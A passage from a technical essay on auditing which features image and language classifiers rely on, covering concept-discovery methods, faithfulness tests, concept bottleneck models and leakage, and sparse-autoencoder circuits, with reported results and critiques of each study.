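The researchers chose the names based on what they call their subjective understanding of the examples. If the examples are all red spots, the channel might respond to any red area or only to small ones. One could test this by recoloring the stripe on the flicker's head, and then changing its shape but not its color.

### Channel 361

Achtibat and colleagues also traced a watermark through a network trained on ImageNet. In a photograph of a safe, the heat map highlighted a horizontal band across the middle containing a watermark. They identified the six channels in a late layer that contributed most within this band. The images that activated these channels most suggested that the channels responded to white strokes. The images chosen by relevance more specifically showed white strokes in written characters.

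The researchers then set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another. The channels had helped the network recognize the safe, but it did not depend on them for the right answer. Achtibat and colleagues conclude that the network could also recognize safes in photographs without watermarks. This is plausible, but they report the test for a single photograph, and the watermark could have affected the answer through channels they left on. Testing the network on photographs of safes without watermarks would be more direct.

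They also searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels, number 361. This channel helped the network recognize whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, because many pictures of these objects had similar watermarks, some hard to see. But the network also used it for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web.

"Watermark channel" would therefore be a misleading name, and "thin white lines" fits all the examples better. The difference matters for repairs because deleting the channel might remove part of the shortcut for safes and mops but could also make the network worse at recognizing pumas. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

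### Concepts spread over several channels

A concept may involve many channels at once, and CRAFT looks for such combinations automatically. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, start with all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, because the aim is to explain the network and not the correct labels. They cut random crops from these images and record each crop's activations. Then they look for a small set of patterns that can be added together to reproduce the activations of every crop:

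activations of a crop ≈ u₁ × pattern 1 + u₂ × pattern 2 + …

No number in the patterns or the amounts u may be negative. For example, if the patterns are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), a crop with activations (4, 2, 3) contains 2 of the first and 3 of the second. Each pattern is a candidate concept, and people interpret it by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

To measure a concept's importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of every concept by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over, and runs the rest of the network on the result. The importance is a total Sobol index:

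importance of a concept = average variance of the output when only that concept varies ÷ variance when all concepts vary

This index can distinguish the sum model of the red disc, 2s + 2c, from the combination model, 4sc, which integrated gradients could not do. If shape and color were the two concepts, their Sobol indices would each be ½ in the sum model and 4/7 in the combination model. The indices in the combination model add up to 8/7, and a sum above 1 shows that the concepts interact.

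When a concept is hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10 percent of crops where it is strongest and repeats the process at an earlier layer, which may split the concept into simpler ones. Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. Non-experts were right 61 percent of the time with the original concepts and 67 percent with those from the earlier layer. For experts, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

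CRAFT also makes a heat map for each concept. One network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". CRAFT attributed this mainly to two concepts, which the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants", and mapped them to the ground and the astronaut's legs. The researchers think the network had learned from photographs of people shoveling snow. That is a good guess, but the concept they named "ski pants" might also be thick white fabric or a pair of bulky legs.

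The researchers then repeated the experiment in which people predicted a model's answers for wolves, leaves and foxes. The table gives average accuracy over three rounds. "Best heat map" is the earlier method that scored highest in each column.

| What people saw while studying | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heat map | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
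| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their heat maps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

For the wolves, people did best when they had both the concepts and their locations. For the foxes, people who saw the concepts did no better than people who saw no explanation. Heat maps had also failed on the foxes, and if the only reason were that they don't show what the model responds to, concepts should have helped. CRAFT may have missed the relevant features, or there may have been no rule to learn.

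### Dictionaries with thousands of entries

CRAFT usually extracts at most a few dozen concepts per class. A sparse autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary of directions, often with more entries than the layer has channels, and describes each image with only a few of them. This helps because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things, as channel 361 did.

The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns a layer's activations, a, into an amount αⱼ for each dictionary entry dⱼ. A decoder multiplies each entry by its amount and adds up the results to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts both parts to make this total as small as possible:

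½ × ‖a − Σ αⱼdⱼ‖² + λ × Σ |αⱼ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes every nonzero amount, so most of them become zero. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

The penalty also affects which concepts the dictionary contains. Suppose one activation measures redness and another roundness, and a red disc gives (1, 1). With the entries "red", (1, 0), and "round", (0, 1), the amounts are 1 and 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single entry for "red and round", also of length 1, needs an amount of only 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If redness and roundness always occur together in the training images, training will favor the combined entry, even if the rest of the network uses only the redness. The entry's example images would all be red discs, so they would not show that the roundness goes unused.

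People can't inspect thousands of entries by hand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) addresses the same difficulty for the individual units of a vision model. It uses a second model, which handles both images and text, to turn examples relevant to each unit into a list of numbers that represents the unit. Auditors can then compare what different models have learned and search the units by text. Typing "watermark" might turn up channel 361. But the search depends on how the second model represents watermarks, and a match shows only that the unit's examples resemble a watermark.

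TCAV tests only the concepts it is given, so the auditor must already suspect a feature. Concept Relevance Propagation, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders can all reveal a feature that nobody suspected, but someone still has to recognize it in the example images, and a faint watermark is easy to miss there too.

### Present but not used

Suppose one activation in a network equals the brightness of a marker, b, another equals the cloudiness of the lungs, c, and the network outputs 4c. A simple classifier could recover b perfectly from the activations, but changing b would not change the output.

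The third step of TCAV tests only whether the network encodes a concept, and the fourth tests whether the output responds to it. Many studies stop after something like the third step. *ICON Decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) criticizes methods that test one concept at a time to see whether a layer encodes it. Such methods flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome or with each other. If sicker patients more often have bedside X-rays, for example, a layer that encodes the disease will also allow fairly good guesses about the type of X-ray. The paper proposes analyzing many concepts together instead.

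Strong activation doesn't prove that the model uses a concept either. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels that all responded to buttons and keys. On pictures of remote controls, two channels for round buttons supported the correct label and one for keyboard layouts counted against it. On pictures of laptops, the pattern nearly reversed. The fourth channel, which mattered for typewriter keyboards, was active on the remote control but had almost no effect on either label.

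*Representation Is Not Reliance* (ICML 2026) studies this difference for shortcuts. The researchers used automatic concept discovery on a network that had learned a shortcut, and followed the resulting concepts from layer to layer. The concepts predicted the label in data containing the shortcut but not in data without that correlation. A network trained without the shortcut could still separate the same concepts from other patterns, so finding a shortcut concept inside a network does not show that the network has learned the shortcut.

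They therefore weakened the image regions that carried the concepts, which changed how much the network's predictions relied on those concepts. Such an intervention is the right kind of evidence that a network relies on a concept. But weakening a region affects everything in it, so the result depends on how closely the region matches the concept.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that a late layer may encode a feature that no longer affects the output, and that a feature may affect the output before a simple classifier can easily read it. The study compared networks' activity on pairs of images with and without a cue. In later layers, the difference could spread beyond the cue's original location while activity at that location still controlled the prediction. An auditor who checks only one layer could therefore miss a cue that the network uses, or report one that it doesn't.

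### Testing a name

A concept's name is a hypothesis about which images will activate it. Suppose an auditor of the hospital's classifier finds a direction whose example images all contain bright L markers, and names it "letter L". If the name is right, a dim L should activate the direction and a bright R should not. The auditor needs new images for this test, because the archive the examples came from contains no bright R. If the bright R activates the direction and the dim L does not, "bright marker" is a better name.

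A correctly named direction may have only a tiny effect on the model's output, so the auditor needs a separate test for reliance. The auditor can ablate the direction, which means removing it from the activations, and measure how far the pneumonia score falls. A direction with a large effect could still have the wrong name.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) combines tests on the image with tests inside the model. After locating possible shortcuts, the researchers cover those regions of the image, then use the same locations to adjust the network's internal activity. Each time, they measure whether the accuracy gap between groups of images shrinks and whether overall accuracy falls. The second measurement matters because damaging a network can narrow the gap by lowering accuracy on every group.

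### When the usual tests are too generous

A concept-based explanation is faithful if its concepts and their importance scores account for the model's output. Researchers often test this by setting the concepts scored as most important to zero and treating a large fall in the output as evidence of faithfulness. Fel and colleagues used such a test to support CRAFT's importance scores.

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja make two objections to setting a concept to zero. Doing so may not fully remove the concept, or may disturb others. It may also produce activations that no real image would, and a network can behave unpredictably on those. The same objections apply to Achtibat and colleagues' switching off 20 channels in the photograph of the safe.

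Another kind of test tries to reproduce the model's output from the explanation. One version rebuilds the activations from the concepts and runs the model's own final layer on them, without using the importance scores. Another trains an extra network with about a million parameters to turn the concepts into an output, so a close match may be partly due to that network rather than the explanation.

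Kumar and Ahuja checked these tests on explanations whose quality they knew. They began with a perfect explanation of the final layer, made from the layer's own weights. They then replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and later the concepts too. The test that doesn't use importance scores still gave a perfect result when only the scores were random. With the extra network, the reconstructed top label matched the model's for 9 percent of images under the perfect explanation and for 98 percent when both the scores and the concepts were random.

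Their own test, SURF, uses only simple arithmetic. For each class, it multiplies the amount of every concept by its importance to that class and adds the results. If an image contains 2 of one concept and 1 of another, with importances of 3 and −1, the class gets a score of 5. SURF then compares all the classes' scores with the model's.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that recognizes objects, with five concepts per class. "Misplaced probability" is the share of the model's probability that the explanation assigns to the wrong labels, so 0 is perfect. ICE is an earlier method that factors activations much as CRAFT does. MCD describes each concept with several directions instead of one.

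| Explanation | Misplaced probability | Same top label as the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 19.5% | 99.2% |
| MCD | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| ICE | 62.8% | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 87.8% | 90.6% |
| Random concepts and importances | 88.3% | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods they tested is faithful. The sparse autoencoder came closest but still misplaced about a fifth of the probability. Checking only the top label would have missed most of these errors.

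CRAFT's explanation matched the model's top label nine times out of ten, while a random explanation almost never did. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance rather than weights that add up to a class score, so they may rank the labels well without reproducing the model's confidence. CRAFT also finds its concepts separately for each class, while SURF tests them on images of every class. The figures are therefore a good reason not to treat CRAFT's scores as a full account of the model, but they don't show that its concepts are meaningless. SURF works only on a network's final layer, so it can't check explanations of earlier layers.

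### Hiding a named concept

Hide and Seek, the method that Tokas and colleagues proposed in October 2026, needs only the model's outputs. The auditor types a concept such as "smiling". A separate model for images and text finds the 50 images that best match the concept and marks the patches where it appears, about 7 percent of each image. The software then covers those patches and measures how far the audited model's output falls.

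In their main comparison, the results agreed better with the correct answers than TCAV's did. But the researchers had obtained those answers by covering concepts, as their method does, which favored it. They therefore ran another test with a shortcut of varying strength. They put a colored block, with one color per class, in a fixed place on a share of the training images, and trained a separate classifier for each share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. As the block became more useful, the classifiers did worse without it, which suggests that they relied less on real features such as hair or eyeglasses. A good method should give those features lower scores as the share increases.

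The table shows how closely the average score for real features followed the classifiers' ability to manage without the block. A correlation of 1 would be ideal. (The paper describes this ability in two ways, as accuracy on clean images and as the gap between that and accuracy on images with blocks, but a growing reliance on the block should lower both.)

| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
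| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |

Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant. This is fairly strong evidence that Hide and Seek tracks changes in overall reliance better than TCAV. It doesn't show that Hide and Seek would have revealed the classifier's reliance on the block, because the block was not among the concepts tested. An auditor would have seen low scores for hair and eyeglasses without learning what the classifier was using instead.

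Like TCAV, the method needs the auditor to name the feature first. It also cannot test features without a location, such as lighting. Covering a mouth to test "smiling" also covers any lipstick, so if a classifier that predicts sex from faces changes its prediction, the method credits "smiling" even if the lipstick caused the change. One of the seven ways of covering a patch changes only its hue, which can separate color from shape, but the software chooses the covering automatically. The method is essentially an occlusion test labeled with the auditor's word, so the auditor still needs to check separately that the label is right.

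### A dictionary that doesn't depend on the model

Concepts found inside one network may have no counterpart in another, which makes it hard to compare the networks' strategies. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, October 2026) proposes defining the concepts in the input itself. Its method, DictXAI, describes each image as a sum of a few dictionary entries, using the same two loss terms as a sparse autoencoder but applying them to pixels instead of activations. It keeps whatever the entries fail to reproduce as a remainder, so the model still receives the exact original image. An attribution method then scores the entries instead of the pixels. With occlusion, for example, an entry's score is how much subtracting it from the image lowers the model's output.

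The dictionary can be learned from data, built from a formula or taken from laboratory measurements. A learned dictionary of 800 entries for small pictures of handwritten digits consisted mostly of short strokes. A dictionary of about 10,000 stripe patterns built from a formula reproduced the digits less accurately, but each entry had a known position, angle and size, so the researchers did not have to guess what it represented.

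Researchers tested DictXAI by adding a watermark to every picture of a 6 in a training set. They tried three watermarks: a horizontal stripe, a dotted line and a small signature. They removed the dictionary entries that contributed most to the classifier's use of the watermark, then trained a new classifier on the cleaned pictures. On test pictures with watermarks spread evenly across all the digits, the new classifier's accuracy was at most 0.7 percentage points below that of a classifier trained without watermarks. When they instead removed pixels using layer-wise relevance propagation, the retrained classifier still relied somewhat on the watermark.

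This result is good evidence for repair but not for discovery, because the researchers chose the entries using a mask that showed exactly where the watermark was. Digits are also unusually simple. A dictionary of strokes can describe a 6, but fur or a collapsed lung would need much more complicated entries.

Their study of heart recordings is more useful for identification. They trained a network to tell whether the main spike of each heartbeat, the QRS complex, was narrow or wide, and it was right 95 percent of the time. An ordinary heat map highlighted the tall parts of the spikes, which is consistent with the network using their height. DictXAI used 300,000 waveforms of known shape and duration, and its scores indicated that the network mainly detected wide spikes. The researchers could see this because they had included duration in the dictionary. An auditor using a fixed dictionary like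 this one doesn't have to suspect a particular waveform in advance, but someone has to choose which properties vary across the waveforms.

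## When the name is right and the location is wrong

Developers can choose the concepts first and train a network to use them, instead of searching a finished network for concepts. A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts, such as "red beak" or "striped wing", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. A score named "red beak" may still depend on the bird's head, its whole body or the cliff behind it, so naming every score may not solve the problem of identification.

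Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the standard design. One network, g, turns an image x into concept scores, and a second, f, turns the scores into a prediction, f(g(x)). Developers can train the two separately, one after the other, or jointly. Joint training minimizes:

error on the label + λ × error on the concepts

A larger λ gives the concepts more weight. Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. The jointly trained bird model named the right species in 80 percent of test photographs, compared with 82.5 percent for an ordinary network. About 97 percent of the jointly trained model's concept predictions were correct. Users can correct a concept score and see how the prediction changes.

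A model can predict a concept accurately while relying on the wrong part of the image. Suppose all the red-beaked birds in a collection are puffins on cliffs, and no other bird appears on a cliff. A model can then score "red beak" perfectly by detecting cliffs. Its explanation, "puffin, because of the red beak", would look sensible, but the model would wrongly detect a red beak on a gull on a cliff and miss the real one on a puffin in a zoo. A heat map of the "red beak" score could expose the mistake by highlighting the cliff.

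Koh and colleagues tested for this kind of problem by pasting each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffling the backgrounds for testing. The concept models named the wrong species in 48 to 50 percent of pictures, and an ordinary network did so in 63 percent. Concepts helped because several species share each one, so it appears against several backgrounds. But the concept models still got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per picture, twice as many as on ordinary photographs. Some concept scores probably depended on the background, although pasted pictures may also be harder to read.

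### Looking for the beak

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made heat maps for individual concept scores in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). The map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and none of three attribution methods highlighted the leg for "leg color".

They also reduced the knee model to one concept at a time. When they predicted the arthritis grade from a concept's true value, the typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When the jointly trained model used only its own score for that concept, the error was lower, between 0.44 and 0.50. The score must have carried extra information about the grade, which researchers call leakage. This can happen because a score is a decimal, not a yes or no. For example, if four bird species have red beaks and the model scores them 0.91, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.97, the second network can distinguish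 them from the "red beak" score alone.

In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) measured how far the brightest point of each concept's map was from the named body part. With layer-wise relevance propagation, the distance averaged about 100 pixels in pictures 299 pixels wide. The maps often highlighted the bird's eye, whatever the concept. Furby and colleagues warn that a map seen alone can mislead. For example, a map that highlights the eye looks right for "black eye", but the map for "pointed wings" highlights the eye too.

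Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing heat-map methods might not suit concept models, but hiding the body part offers another way to check their finding. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) covered either the part a concept names or an unrelated part, then measured how far the concept's score moved on a scale from 0 to 1. In bird photographs, covering the named part moved the score by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. In one example, covering the tail left the score for "tail color" unchanged. The researchers think the model infers the tail's color from the head or body, which will often give the right answer but would fail on a bird with an unusual tail.

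### Correlated concepts

A model is especially likely to look in the wrong place when two concepts usually appear together. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) studied this in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, using generated pictures of simple 3D objects. In one training set, every picture had either both a ring and a ball made of flat triangles, or neither. On test pictures where the two appeared independently, the model was right about the ring 99.5 percent of the time and about the ball 43.1 percent of the time. It had evidently learned to detect the ring and used it to score both concepts. When the pair was a cube and a smooth sphere, the model learned neither properly (66.1 and 78.4 percent correct).

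An ordinary test set can hide this, like other shortcuts, but checking locations helped reveal it. For a model trained with a slightly weaker correlation, the heat maps for "ball" often peaked away from the ball, and removing the ball often didn't change the answer.

Heidemann and colleagues saw similar behavior on traffic signs, where the digits 1 and 2 often appear together. Erasing the 1 hardly changed the score for "number 1", but erasing the 2 changed the scores for both digits. Results varied between training runs, so some models may have used other features.

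Giving extra weight to training pictures that contain only one of the two concepts reduced the problem. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy on the ball from 71.9 to 80.6 percent. If the two concepts always appear together, there are no such pictures to weight.

### Where a bird model's accuracy comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined models trained on the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used. They first trained classifiers to name the species using only people's concept labels for each photograph. The best classifier was 37.5 percent accurate, while widely used concept models exceed 70 percent. A single worker labeled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels can't record shades of color that a network can detect. The 37.5 percent is therefore a reference point rather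 than an upper limit, but the large gap still needs explaining.

The training labels are part of the explanation. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues set each species' labels by majority vote. If most crows in the collection have black wings, every crow photograph gets the label "black wing", even when the wing is hidden. These labels match those for individual photographs only about 82 percent of the time. A model that recognizes the species can get all 112 concepts right without examining the parts they name. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat near-perfect concept accuracy on these labels as a sign that a model is recognizing species.

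They identified four design choices that could let information about the species into the concept scores:

- Each internal feature may draw on most or all of the image, so a beak score can use the background or the tail.
- All concepts may share one set of features, which encourages the network to learn features that help with many concepts at once.
- A score may grow with the overall strength of the features as well as with how well they match the concept, so strong features can raise many scores together.
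- Joint training rewards scores for helping to predict the species, whether or not they match their names.

To measure this leakage, the researchers trained several versions of a model, froze their concept scores and fitted a simple classifier to predict the species from those scores. The table shows versions with separate features for each concept. The pictures were 224 pixels wide.

| Area each feature can draw on | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
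|---|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33-pixel patch | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 33-pixel patch | Concepts and species | 70.6% | 55.0% |
| 17-pixel patch | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9-pixel patch | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Limiting the features to 33-pixel patches brought species accuracy close to the 37 percent reference point. Joint training raised species accuracy again but made the concepts much less accurate. The evidence on the other two choices is weaker. Sharing features lowered species accuracy in this experiment, and the comparison did not vary how scores depend on feature strength. The patch-based networks may also differ from the ordinary one in ways other than the area they can use. Smaller patches aren't always better, because a patch 9 pixels wide can't contain a wing pattern.

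With the 33-pixel version, the researchers could trace each score to the patch that produced it without an attribution method. For photographs in which the named body part was visible and the model had correctly reported the concept, they checked how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the part.

| Body part named by the concept | Trained on one set of labels per species | Trained on labels for each photograph |
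|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When all photographs of a species shared one set of labels, the model often scored body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is very useful for recognizing a species. Restricting each score to a small patch did not make the model choose the right patch. Labeling each photograph individually helped with bodies and wings but hardly helped with legs.

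The researchers also tested a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers but shows the user only one score for each. Blurring the named part lowered this score by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.017 for a random patch. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases. A user watching the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

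### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts rarely contains everything a task requires. With only 22 bird concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage named the right species 47.6 percent of the time. A model with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3 percent, with nearly the same concept accuracy. Correcting the second model's concept scores still improved its predictions, because training had penalized mistakes it made when given the true concepts.

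This is a good argument for keeping the unnamed values when accuracy matters, and Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be harmless. But an auditor still has to find out what those values respond to. Espinosa Zarlenga's tests also don't show whether the "red beak" score comes from the beak, since a model can respond well to corrections even if it normally computes that score from the head.

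*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) proposes assigning each concept to one body part in advance, so that the model computes the concept's score only from that part's features. This gives stronger control than a heat map made after training. But the features come from a large pretrained network, so those labeled "beak" may already contain information from the rest of the picture.

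### A sheep's nose

A study of sheep shows that a model can also find the right part of the face and give the feature there the wrong name. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, trained a concept model to judge pain from photographs. Their system takes the eyes, ears and nose, scores eight named states such as "ear rotated", and predicts the level of pain from those scores alone. A nose with a shallow U shape indicates a relaxed animal, and one with an extended V shape indicates severe pain.

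In twelve test photographs, the model labeled six of the eleven noses "extended V", although annotators had labeled all six "shallow U". An extended V is supposed to indicate severe pain, but each time the label counted toward "no pain". The collection contained only one real extended V, not nearly enough to learn from, so the model had apparently attached the name to some other cue common in pain-free sheep.

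That cue may not even have come from the nose, because the model shares information between neighboring parts before scoring them. Removing this sharing raised concept accuracy from 80.1 to 91.1 percent but lowered agreement with the correct pain level from 0.524 to 0.446, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information from the whole face helped the model judge pain but made the scores for individual parts less trustworthy.

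The researchers also trained a version without labels for the individual parts. Its agreement on pain was 0.528, practically unchanged, but its concept accuracy was only 10.9 percent. An auditor who checked only the pain predictions would not have known that the names had become meaningless. The original model's concept accuracy was 80.1 percent, which is lower than the 86.9 percent it would have scored by always choosing the most common state for each part. But the model had learned some of the rare signs, as it found 52.5 percent of the rotated ears even though only 9.1 percent of ears were rotated.

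### Text on the packet and text in the margin

In the puffin example, the location shows that the name is wrong, but location can also matter when the name is right. Suppose a pharmacy trains two models to identify medicines from photographs of their packets. One model reads the drug's name on the packet, as a pharmacist would. The other reads a caption the supplier printed in the margin. An auditor who tests the concept "printed text" will find that both models rely on it, and erasing all the text will lower both models' confidence.

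An auditor can tell the two models apart by covering the text in one place at a time. The first model's confidence might fall from 0.95 to 0.20 when the name on the packet is covered, but stay at 0.95 when the caption is covered. The second model would show the reverse. It could fail on photographs from a supplier that doesn't print captions, or give the wrong answer when someone puts the wrong caption beside a packet. If the auditor reported only that "the model uses text", the pharmacy would not know which model was safe to use.

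Real models have the same ambiguity. In one network, an internal channel that responded to thin white lines helped the network recognize a puma by its whiskers and a mop by a watermark. The name "thin white lines" was accurate in both cases, but the watermark was not part of the mop.

An auditor can reasonably describe "text on the packet" and "text in the margin" as two different features. Because these names include the location, the auditor still has to find out where the text is before choosing between them.

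### Features spread over the whole image

Some concepts have no particular location. For example, any patch is a valid place to detect a pink tint that covers an entire photograph. Raman and colleagues treat the whole image as the relevant region for such a concept, so every model passes their location test automatically. Saralajew and colleagues left size, shape and main color out of their location test because these concepts don't belong to a single body part. Neither test can show whether a model computes such concepts properly.

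The objection holds for a uniform tint, which an auditor can test by changing the color of the whole image. But many features that cover a large area still belong to one object. For example, a bird's size has no single location on its body, but a model that scores "large bird" based on the open sea behind the bird is using the wrong evidence. Pasting the same bird onto a different background would reveal this.

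The same question can arise about color in skin photographs. When DeGrave and colleagues made whole images pinker, the outputs of two skin-cancer classifiers changed, but this couldn't show whether the color of the growth or of the skin around it mattered more. An auditor could tint each area separately. Because this would also change the contrast between them, the auditor would need to compare the results with those from tinting the whole image, which leaves the contrast nearly the same.

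## Language models: from the highlighted word to the property used

A word has several properties at once, as the metal marker did, so text poses the same difficulty for an auditor as photographs, even though the auditor can replace one word and leave the rest alone, and each word already has a meaning. Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications, and the heat map of one letter highlights "husband" in the opening sentence, "My husband supports me." The model may respond to the word's meaning, because a husband can bring a second income. It may respond to the word's position near the start, or to its order relative to "supports", since "I support my husband" describes a different household. It may also respond to what the word implies about the writer, who is probably a woman.

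Testing these possibilities requires different edits. Replacing "husband" with "wife" keeps the second income, the position and the order, but changes the writer's probable sex. Moving the sentence to the end of the letter changes only its position. The bank needs both results, because fixing a model that penalizes women is different from fixing one that gives the first sentence too much weight.

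### Made-up words

Some classifiers that judge whether a movie review is positive learn to ignore most of the review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little by itself, and the same words in another order would not be a rating. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted similar shortcuts in movie reviews and online comments to see which attribution methods could locate them. They used three kinds of cue:

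- One made-up word that determines the label
- A made-up word that determines the label only if a second made-up word is also present
- Two made-up words whose order determines the label

For the two-word cues, the researchers also put single made-up words into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither word alone predicted the label. Models trained with the cues were right on at least 99.7 percent of new texts containing them, while models trained without the cues were right on 50 percent of the same texts, so the cues must have made the difference.

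The table shows results on short movie reviews for BERT, a widely used language model, and an LSTM, an older design that processes words in sequence. It gives how many of the planted words each method ranked at the top, meaning first for a single word and in the first two places for a pair. All the methods score words by their effect on the output. LIME does this by hiding random sets of words and fitting a simple linear model to the results.

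| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

The size of the gradient found nearly all of the paired words for BERT but only about half for the LSTM. Gradient times input did well for the LSTM and badly for BERT. An auditor who picked a method because it had worked on another model could easily miss the cue. For BERT on one ordinary review, one of the four methods gave the word "eastwood" the highest score of any word, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in between.

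Even a perfect score in this table would not show which rule the model uses. Suppose a review has the made-up word "zib" in its first sentence and "wug" in its last, and the model outputs 4. Three rules could produce that output, and under each one the model outputs 0 when the rule isn't met.

| Rule | Drop after deleting either word | Drop after swapping the words | Drop after moving both to the last sentence, in the same order |
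|---|---|---|---|
| "Zib" comes before "wug" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both words are present | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are present, with "zib" in the first sentence | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Deleting words one at a time gives "zib" and "wug" a score of 4 under every rule, so the three heat maps are identical. Swapping the words and moving them next to each other is enough to tell the rules apart. An auditor could also compare many highlighted reviews and notice that "zib" always comes first in the positive ones, but Bastings and colleagues doubt that people would easily spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlighted texts. They also warn that importance scores don't reveal interactions between inputs.

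### A noun and its verb

Inspecting a model's internal activity can show how it uses word order. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model that predicts the next word of a text, chooses between singular and plural verbs. After "The athlete that the managers like", the right verb is "does", because it has to agree with "athlete" and not with the nearer noun, "managers". A heat map that highlighted both nouns would not show whether the model used their meaning, their number or their place in the sentence.

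To isolate number, the researchers compared phrases that differ only in that respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They trained sparse autoencoders to describe the model's activity with entries from a large dictionary, then looked for entries that affected the verb:

effect of an entry = preference for "are" over "is" after "The teacher", with the entry set to its value for "The teachers" − the same preference with the entry left alone

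The preference is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". Testing every entry separately would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects with a version of integrated gradients that runs between an entry's two values.

For sentences like the one about the athlete, some of the important entries responded to whether the main subject was singular or plural. Others detected the start of the clause "that the managers like", which the model used to carry the subject's number to the end of the clause. A third group made singular or plural verbs more likely. These entries give a much better explanation of how the model uses "athlete" than highlighting the word could.

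The explanation is far from complete, though. To keep the labeling manageable, Marks and colleagues included only 86 parts with large effects. When they set the rest of the model, except its earliest layers, to average values, about 21 percent of its preference for the right verb remained.

### Male professors and female nurses

The same study used dictionary entries to repair a classifier. The researchers trained it on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label just as well as profession did. They then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

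They found 67 entries and other internal parts that affected the classifier's accuracy on the training biographies. To learn what triggered each one and what it did, they read texts that activated it strongly and checked which words became more or less likely when they removed it from the language model. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. Some of the 55 promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. In a further version, they then retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

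| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer matches gender | Correct profession in the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 entries removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 entries removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
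| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

"Answer matches gender" means that the classifier answered "professor" for a man or "nurse" for a woman. A classifier that ignored gender would do this half the time. Since the four groups are equal in size, the first row implies that the original classifier correctly classified about 99 percent of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 24 percent of the female professors and male nurses.

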